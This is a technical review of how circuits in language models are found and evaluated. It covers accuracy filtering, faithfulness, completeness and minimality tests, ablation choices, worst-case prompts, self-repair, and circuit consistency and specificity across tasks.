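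Judging only by which model-task pairs appear in the results, the selection for tasks with listed answers seems consistent with a ranked-choice cutoff anywhere between 73% and 79%. The results include Gemma 2 2B on the easy science questions and Llama on the hard ones, both at 79%, but not Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the easy ones, at 73%. For arithmetic, Gemma and Qwen were left out because they split numbers into separate digits.

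The requirement about counterfactual prompts also matters. Qwen's accuracy on the easy science questions drops from 73% to 66% when the options are labelled with the digits 1 to 4 instead of the letters A to D. With randomly chosen letters, it drops to 26%, about chance level. Patching between an original question and its random-letter version would compare a prompt the model can usually answer with one it can't.

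Rai and colleagues say that studying circuits is meaningful only for behaviours "the model reliably exhibits", so they test each model only on tasks where it is reasonably accurate. They used GPT-2 small for only two of their four tasks, IOI and completing repeated sequences. But their reason supports only a weaker filter, which would require the model to behave consistently. A model that always picked the repeated name in IOI would pass that filter with an accuracy of zero. Filtering by accuracy is a sensible shortcut for researchers who want a circuit for a task, but it also removes consistent errors, which may be among the behaviours most worth explaining.

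High accuracy can even be a reason to leave a task out. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. It omits addition and the colour questions because the test sets contained only seven and five such mistakes, respectively. It includes Gemma on the hard science questions, where the model got 38% of the prompts used for discovery wrong. Mueller and colleagues' main circuit results leave out that pair of model and task.

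### Keeping only the prompts that the model gets right

Some researchers also filter individual prompts. In a separate part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues look for where a model represents an intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. For this part, they drop every example in which the model gets the original prompt or any of its counterfactuals wrong.

Keeping only examples where the model answers both the original and counterfactual prompts correctly makes a failed intervention easier to interpret. If the model can't add 17 and 25, a wrong answer after an intervention doesn't show that the researchers looked in the wrong place. Filtering on both prompts also detects when a model always gives the same answer. If a model answers A to every four-option question, for example, it might be right a quarter of the time. Filtering on the original prompts alone would keep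 those cases, and the model would have 100% accuracy on them. But if the counterfactual moves the right answer to another letter, the model must get one of the two prompts wrong, so filtering on both removes every example.

Keeping only the pairs that the model solves means that the claim covers fewer prompts. Gemma gets 65% of the additions right by free generation. If its errors on the two prompts of a pair were independent, it would get both right in only about 42% of pairs. A result about the carried 1 would then apply to additions that Gemma can do, and a paper that presented it as the way Gemma adds would be overgeneralising to the failures it had excluded. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

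Overall scores can hide a model's failures even if nobody filters them out. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. They tested Wang and colleagues' circuit on all 884 and on a sample of the others, using mean ablation. Its faithfulness was 0.956. The circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Since there are only two names, the circuit chose the right one on the other 84.8%. The model's errors are so rare that the circuit still agrees with it on nearly 99% of prompts overall.

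Three circuits from automated methods also reproduced few of the errors (11.4% to 41.7%), even though the researchers had fitted them to the model's whole output distribution rather than to the right answers.

Rarity doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce errors less often than right answers. Gemma gets many of the hard science questions wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of its edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Another possible reason is that models tend to make errors on prompts where the top two answers are nearly tied, so that any small disturbance changes the outcome. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers where the top two were equally close. For Llama on the hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, 54.9% of errors and 46.7% of the equally close right answers,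 so it did no worse on errors than on comparable right answers. On IOI, however, the gap between right answers and errors remained after matching.

Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that GPT-2's IOI errors are not just noise that no circuit should have to reproduce. They searched for attention heads, each at particular positions in the sentence, that would make the circuit reproduce the errors when added to it. On new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on the model's right answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

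Many of these errors depended on the object in the sentence. The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". The circuit then switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The usual description of IOI mentions only the names, so mistakes that depend on the object will look erratic to anyone using it.

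Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, and reporting how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. If both are wrong but give different answers, that counts as a disagreement. This lets researchers look at the successes separately without dropping the failures.

### What a behavioural check should report

Before presenting a circuit, researchers should report the model's accuracy on the original and counterfactual prompts and state which candidate answers they compared. They also need a continuous metric. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small's top answer on the year-span task is always right, so accuracy alone would not show how much probability the model gives to invalid years, which the probability difference captures.

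Neither kind of average can distinguish the erratic model from the mixed one, so the check should include the spread over prompts. The mixed model's logit differences have a standard deviation of about 3, even though their average is close to zero. A large spread gives researchers a reason to look for whatever separates the prompts, though it doesn't prove that there are two habits. The spread can be informative even for a successful model. Hanna and colleagues report a standard deviation of 19.3 points for the probability difference. Because no prompt can score above 100%, some prompts must score below about 62%.

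A model that always gives the same answer can have perfect accuracy and no spread, so constant output needs its own control. Cutoff sharpness serves this purpose when the answers are years. A more general control is to count how often the model's answer changes when the counterfactual prompt requires a different one. This would also help interpret GPT-2 small's 30% accuracy on the colour questions, which is 15 right answers out of 50. Guessing would give 12 or 13 on average, and so would always choosing the same letter if the right answers were evenly distributed among the letters.

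### Failure doesn't prove that the computation is missing

A model that fails a task may still contain the computation the task requires. GPT-2 small, for example, has a circuit for favouring larger numbers, but a researcher who tested it only on "17YY is smaller than 17" could wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

Patching and ablation identify parts of a network by their effect on its output. If later parts of the network ignore or override a computation, removing it may not change the output, in which case these methods will miss it. They can therefore find a task's circuit only if the model can solve the task, a condition called solvability. Showing that a failing model contains an unused computation for the task requires a different kind of evidence.

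## Ablation tests: is the circuit sufficient, necessary and minimal?

A faithfulness score tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, researchers ablate the circuit itself and see whether the behaviour disappears. The whole model would pass both tests, so researchers also need to check that the circuit has no unnecessary parts.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

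Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria. Here F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, M is the full model, and C \ K is the circuit without a set of components K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for at least one subset K of the other components.

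The IOI circuit's faithfulness gap is 0.46 out of 3.56. A circuit is complete if it and the full model still perform about equally well after researchers remove the same components from both. If the full model does much better, it must have parts outside the circuit that can do the task.

A faithful circuit can be incomplete if it leaves out a backup component. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván imagine a task with two halves. Component A does one half and B1 does the other. B1 also suppresses B2, which could do B1's half. The circuit {A, B1} is perfectly faithful because it scores 1, the same as the full model. Removing B1 cuts the circuit's score to 0.5, but the full model still scores 1 because B2 takes over. This gap of 0.5 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

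The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small behave like B2. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They chose as backups the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout. Only four closely resemble name movers before the knockout. Two others copy both names equally, and one mostly copies the wrong name.

Checking completeness fully would mean trying every subset of the circuit, and its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then ran a greedy search, adding one component at a time to K to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. (The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) The IOI circuit is therefore not complete by the strict definition.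 The sets that the search found usually mixed several classes of heads and had no obvious interpretation.

For the minimality test, the researchers found a suitable K for every head, but the threshold was low. Some heads changed the score by only about 1% of the full model's logit difference, or 0.04.

They also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but testing random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Completeness therefore distinguishes a poor circuit from a better one that is equally faithful, but a circuit's result depends on how hard the researchers search for a K that reveals a large gap.

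### A minimal circuit can contain a smaller one

Niels and Iván also show that a circuit can meet all three criteria and still contain parts it doesn't need. Suppose component A does the task perfectly, a second component always outputs −1, and a third always outputs +1. The model adds up all three outputs, so the constants cancel. Zero-ablating only one of the constants makes the answer wrong, so each counts as necessary. The circuit {A, −1, +1} is therefore minimal, and it is also faithful and complete, but A alone meets all three criteria too.

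The problem is that the definition considers components one at a time. If the researchers treated the two constants as a single node, removing that node would change nothing, so the larger circuit would no longer be minimal. Whether a circuit is minimal can therefore depend on how finely the researchers divide up the model.

This example relies on zero ablation. Mean or resampling ablation would replace each constant with itself, correctly showing that neither matters. However, two components whose outputs vary with the prompt and always cancel each other out would cause the same problem under resampling.

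A bad completeness score doesn't always mean that the circuit is missing something. The circuit {A, −1} gives wrong answers, so it fails completeness even with K empty, but removing a component makes it complete.

### Statistical tests on six circuits

A faithfulness gap is hard to judge without something to compare it with, so Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit. The circuit should perform as well as the model (mechanism preservation), removing it should remove the model's ability to do the task (mechanism localisation), and it should have no redundant edges (minimality).

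Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researchers reject only if the data would be improbable under it. In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the researchers reject that hypothesis.

The **equivalence** test checks for preservation. The null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The researchers count the prompts on which the circuit scores higher, ignoring the size of the difference. A circuit that was very slightly worse on every prompt would therefore fail, while one that was far better on half of the prompts and far worse on the rest would pass.

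**Independence** tests whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit. If it is, the model's score with the circuit removed should be unrelated to the full model's score on the same prompt. The researchers measure the dependence between the two scores, including non-linear dependence, then shuffle one set of scores many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.

To test **minimality**, the researchers compare each edge in the circuit with edges they assume are irrelevant. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the edges the path added, and measure how much the score changes. Repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times gives a reference distribution. The null hypothesis for each real edge is that removing it has a larger effect than 90% of the removals in that distribution. If the researchers can reject this for even one edge, after correcting for the number of edges they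 test, the circuit fails the minimality test.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two are in tiny transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into model weights, so the true circuit is known. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. The other four come from trained models. These include the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

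| Circuit | Model | Equivalence (how often the circuit outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Compiled transformers | Pass by design | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | Two layers, attention only | Fails (3%) | Passes (0.67) | Passes |
| Docstring | Four layers, attention only | Fails (10%) | Fails (0.01) | Passes in the main results |
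| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fails (24%) | Fails (0.01) | Fails |
| Greater-than, simplified | GPT-2 small | Fails (7%) | Fails (below 0.001) | Fails |

The Tracr circuits fit the ideal, which is some reassurance that the tests measure the right thing. But the researchers didn't run the equivalence test on these circuits, because it only counts wins and a Tracr circuit always ties with its model.

The induction circuit passes two of the three tests, the best result for a trained model. Its pass on the independence test doesn't prove independence, because the test can miss a dependence, especially in a small sample. The circuit's data came from only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss real departures from the ideal.

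It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The main text says it does, but an appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges can be distinguished from the irrelevant ones. The main text also notes that a few of the circuit's edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the two GPT-2 circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Their greater-than circuit is a simplified version of Hanna and colleagues' circuit, so the result doesn't directly apply to the original.

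Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. To test sufficiency, the researchers drew 100 random circuits of a given size, each made of paths from input to output, and checked whether the proposed circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits that were 90% as large as the whole model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size will usually lack something important. If it included each edge with 90% probability, it would contain every edge of a 50-edge circuit only 0.5% of the time.

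A circuit passes the test for partial necessity if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

Shi and colleagues also found that, for IOI and greater-than, ablating the *entire* model did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This happened when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not with zero ablation. One possible reason is that replacing everything gives the model's normal answer to the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts and puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. The researchers conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its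 quality.

### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues show how much the choice of ablation matters. The IOI circuit is a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges at the specified positions, which matches the circuit's definition better, the median score was well over 100% of the full model's logit difference. Resampling generally gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring token positions lowered them further. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero. If Wang and colleagues had seen such scores, they might have chosen different edges.

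The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average, 2.25, by the model's, 2.5, gives 90%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

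The scores for individual prompts also vary widely. A few are in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model hardly favours either name on those prompts, but even the middle half of the scores covers a wide range. So the IOI circuit's faithfulness of 87% is due more to overshoots and undershoots partly cancelling than to the circuit reproducing most of the behaviour on every prompt.

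Some choices of ablation method are clear. Researchers who claim that a set of edges forms the circuit, for example, should ablate edges. But no replacement value is simply correct, because the value partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the Tracr model that computes the proportion of x's. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information and makes the edge seem essential, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy and makes the edge seem useless.

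An earlier study tested three automatic discovery methods against the circuit obtained with zero ablation and concluded that they missed parts of the true circuit. But the methods themselves use resampling or an approximation of it. When Miller and colleagues scored edge-level versions of the methods against the circuit obtained with resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

The same choice arises for IOI. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for finding everything that leads to the right name, including whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation is better for finding how the model chooses between names, given that it will output one. Both are reasonable to study, but they are different tasks and can have different circuits.

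### Worst cases

Researchers who want to rely on a circuit need to know how badly it can fail, not just how well it does on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits on a million pairs of prompts each, combining 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones. For each pair, it measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, which is zero when the two match. With natural logarithms, the divergence would be about 5 if the model were certain of a word to which the circuit gave a probability of 0.7%.

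| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt was ordinary: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Six of the ten worst pairs fit this explanation, but the other four involve a basketball.

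Another possible explanation is that the ablated components carry information about gender that conflicts with the clean prompt. In all ten pairs on the list, the right answer is a typically female name and the corrupted prompt contains only typically male ones. Ten pairs, several of which share a prompt, are too few to show which explanation is right.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer was the same as the model's. It did worst in these cases because only a few end years are possible after a start year such as 1694, whereas the corrupted year 01 allows nearly all of them.

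The pairing may have been unfair, because the place and object could differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, whereas the original IOI study kept them the same. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that neither should matter according to Wang and colleagues' explanation, but they also repeated the test with matched pairs. The mean for IOI fell from 5.15 to 0.59, so most of the average disagreement came from the mismatch. The worst case was still about 9, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. On such prompts, the circuit confidently repeated the subject's name or gave a name from the corrupted prompt. The difference between the two tests is evidence that components outside the circuit carry information about the place or object that affects the answer.

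A sample can put a bound on a high percentile, but it isn't guaranteed to contain the worst case. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough for 95% confidence that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Calculating this bound takes little enough compute that it can be reported alongside the average.

### Comparing methods for finding circuits

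These studies test individual circuits, most of them found by hand. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues instead compare the methods that find circuits. Each method ranks the model's edges or other components by importance, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness f of the resulting circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. With k for the share of edges in the circuit, the two scores are

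CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) measures how well a method finds components that help performance, so higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits are from reproducing the model's behaviour, so 0 is best. Researchers don't have to choose a circuit size in advance for either score, and a method does well only if it finds small, faithful circuits.

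Random rankings have a CMD of about 0.7. EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge instead of patching each edge in turn, was the best method on average. For IOI, its CMD was 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B. On the hard science questions, its CMD in Llama was 0.22, so good circuits are harder to find for this more realistic task.

Patching each edge exactly does not always work better than estimating the effect of patching it. Exact patching was the best method for IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but its CMD in Qwen 2.5 0.5B was 0.49. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and measured how well each method separated the true edges from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Exact patching scored 0.28, EAP-IG-inputs 0.71 and a variant of EAP-IG-inputs 0.81. Exact patching used fewer examples because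 it is slow, which may explain some of the difference. Like the gradient methods, it also evaluates each edge separately, and the effect of ablating many edges together can be very different from the sum of their individual effects.

CMD gives little weight to circuits small enough to understand. It integrates over circuit size, and circuits with less than 5% of the edges cover only 5% of that range. A method could fail completely at those sizes and still have a CMD near 0.05. The benchmark measures faithfulness but has no counterpart to Wang and colleagues' completeness test, so a method can do well without finding the backups.

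### Self-repair

Backups also occur outside IOI. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using prompts that test factual knowledge. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the model respond.

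McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than usual. Some later MLP blocks that normally suppress the top answer also suppressed it less.

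Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define

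self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Many heads in later layers show self-repair, but it is usually incomplete and varies widely from one word to the next. Sometimes it overcorrects, and the model does better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect has no clear relation to the result of ablation. Researchers therefore can't apply a fixed correction to their ablation scores.

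Some self-repair happens without a backup. Before the model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts.

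For these reasons, a small effect from ablation doesn't show that the model wasn't using a component. Comparing the direct and total effects, or ablating several components together, can reveal some of the cases that ablating one component misses. But the direct effect includes only what a component itself adds to the logits, so it doesn't help find early components that act through later ones.

Self-repair also complicates when a circuit counts as complete. Wang and colleagues' criterion requires the circuit to include backups, and Niels and Iván say one can argue for or against this. A backup that contributes nothing until something breaks doesn't belong in an explanation of how the intact model answers, but it is essential for predicting what happens after someone removes part of the model.

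### From location to algorithm

Because of self-repair, ablation gives better evidence that a component matters than that it doesn't. Researchers have good grounds for saying where a behaviour is located when ablating the circuit does much more damage than ablating comparable parts, and the circuit alone comes close to the model on individual prompts. These grounds cover only the prompts and the kind of ablation tested. The IOI circuit meets the two conditions on average but not on every prompt.

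Miller and colleagues describe causal scrubbing, a stricter method that, unlike these tests, checks the claim about what each part computes. For example, if researchers claim that a component only detects whether a number is even, they replace its activation on one even number with its activation on another. If the claim is right, the output shouldn't change.

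## Comparing circuits across examples and tasks

Ablation tests average over many prompts and usually cover one task at a time, so a circuit can pass them and still be a poor description of how the model does that task. The model might use different components on different prompts, in which case the circuit is a blend that fits none of the prompts well. Or it might use the same components for nearly every task, in which case ablating them would destroy the other tasks too.

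Circuit consistency means that the same components recur across examples of a task. It differs from consistent behaviour, which concerns only the model's answers, because a model can give regular answers while using different components on different examples. Specificity means that removing a task's circuit harms performance on that task more than on other tasks.

### Measuring both properties

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured consistency and specificity in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic (evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"), IOI, the multiple-choice colour questions, and the easy and hard science questions.

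For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. They scored the model's units with two methods, the gradient-based EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that passes credit for the output back from layer to layer without losing any. A prompt's circuit, Cᵢ, was the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit, S, contained every unit that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits.

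The researchers did all this twice, first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and then with single MLP neurons (roughly 230,000 to 350,000). They used three measures:

- Reuse = the average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|, the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity = (accuracy after ablating a random set − accuracy after ablating S) / accuracy of the intact model.
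- Specificity gap = (drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit) − (average drop in the same task's accuracy after ablating each of the other tasks' circuits).

The random set comes from outside S and should contain the same number of units of each type as S. It serves as a control because removing any large part of a model does some damage. Suppose a model gets 90% of a task right, 72% after losing the random set and 18% after losing the task's circuit. Necessity is (72 − 18)/90 = 0.6. Losing the task's circuit lowers accuracy by 90 − 18 = 72 points. If losing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 70 points on average, the specificity gap is only 2 points, so removing almost any of the six circuits would have done about as much damage.

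| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse is true of circuits made of neurons. The pattern held when the researchers replaced zero ablation with mean ablation.

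The overlap between circuits explains much of the difference. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks have an average index of 0.56. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an index of 0.23, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

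Some of this overlap is almost inevitable with such large units. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of its components contains 24 units. On every task, an average of at least 20 of the units EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Ablating any of the circuits therefore removes most of the model's MLP blocks, and it would be surprising if the model could still perform any of the tasks. The size of the units also affects the necessity score. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the random set, so the two sets can't have the same mix of component types. Part of the measured necessity could just reflect that MLP blocks matter more than heads.

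RelP's gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Removing these circuits also does little more damage than removing random ones (their necessity is only 0.11), so there is little damage that could be specific.

The few neurons that recur across a task's prompts are still important. In Gemma 2 2B, a prompt's circuit contains about 24,000 neurons, but on average only about 2,200 appear in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts. Removing these recurring neurons, which are 1% of the model's total, seriously damages performance on most tasks. However, they don't include most of the neurons that the method identifies as important on any one prompt.

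Li and Subramani also tried a third kind of unit in Gemma 2 2B, the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder resembles Goodfire's transcoder, but it learns to reproduce the model's activations instead of imitating its MLP blocks. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for whole components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The specificity gap was about the same for features and neurons (28.3% and 29.7% of baseline accuracy). The feature circuits were not much more consistent than the neuron circuits, but they were about a tenth of the size, which helps anyone interpreting them.

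### When there is no accuracy to lose

Boolean logic is an exception to the pattern. Its component circuits are consistent, but ablating them does little more harm than ablating random components, and its neuron circuits aren't necessary either. In Gemma 2 2B, this is probably because the intact model gets only 51% of the test expressions right, and guessing between "true" and "false" would give about 50%, so ablation can't lower its accuracy by much. Accuracy could fall further in other models (Qwen3 4B gets 88% right), so this may not be the whole explanation.

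The same difficulty arose when the researchers followed a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B, through training. Its accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions stayed near chance for most of training. Accuracy rose sharply in the final phase, when the training data included more curated text, going from 38% to 98% on the colour questions. A necessity score near zero before that rise is no evidence that a circuit was unimportant. Even afterwards, ablating the random set could reduce accuracy on the colour questions as much as ablating the circuit, because this model has only 272 components and removing a handful of them lowers its accuracy a lot. A necessity score is informative only if the intact model has accuracy to lose and the random ablation leaves some of it.

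IOI is a different kind of exception, because all five models get it right practically every time. Ablating IOI's neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged, and so does ablating its 256-feature circuit in Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers instead ablated each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by at least 12, which means its probability fell by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the features common to most IOI prompts represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. That is plausible, since the names differ too. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because a prompt's own top 10% is between about 1,100 and 3,100 features, compared with 256 in the circuit.

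### A fault or a sign of reusable parts?

A circuit that works equally well for addition and science questions explains little about how the model adds. It is also a poor target for changing one ability without affecting the others. From this point of view, low specificity means that the search for the circuit has failed.

However, this assumes that different tasks should have different circuits. Li and Subramani point out that training might instead favour general operations that many tasks can use, such as finding a relevant item earlier in the text. Such reuse could partly explain why models generalise, and the shared parts would be worth studying in their own right.

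In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it retrieves little from the prompt. Another may perform a reusable operation. From the end of the prompt, it sends 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the Boolean values in logic and 47% to the names in IOI. But this evidence covers only where the head attends, on 16 prompts per task, and the researchers haven't yet analysed the MLP blocks.

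Earlier studies, such as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's comparison of IOI with a task about coloured objects (2024), took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani reply that the circuits of unrelated tasks overlap too. Two circuits may share a component because every task needs it, for example to turn tokens into a usable form, or because it does different jobs for different tasks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and the neuron circuits of most pairs of tasks hardly overlap, so two tasks can share a block but use mostly different neurons within it.

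Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so addition seems to have some components of its own. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task they belonged to.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

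Reuse measures whether the same units recur. Neither reuse nor a high faithfulness score can show whether those units do the same thing each time. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this problem by running a single circuit search on prompts from two tasks, simple addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains.

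The table gives faithfulness for circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found with EAP-IG.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits fail on each other's task, so they evidently don't describe one common mechanism. Yet the search on the mixture returned a single circuit that works for both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It looks like two circuits combined into one. (It even does better on entity binding than the circuit found on entity binding alone, which has the same number of edges. The search clearly doesn't always find the best circuit of a given size.)

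The researchers found similar results with two other models and two other search methods. In this case, they knew that the dataset contained two tasks, but if a dataset for one task contains prompts that the model handles in two ways, the score will not show this.

To check whether that happens, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated sequence. Each variant keeps the rule that determines the right answer but changes the complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, an IOI sentence might have three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. They counted the test as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could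 explain.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals don't show how common failed transfer is across tasks. A modest loss can also count as a failure, because the threshold only excludes chance. But some losses were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth.

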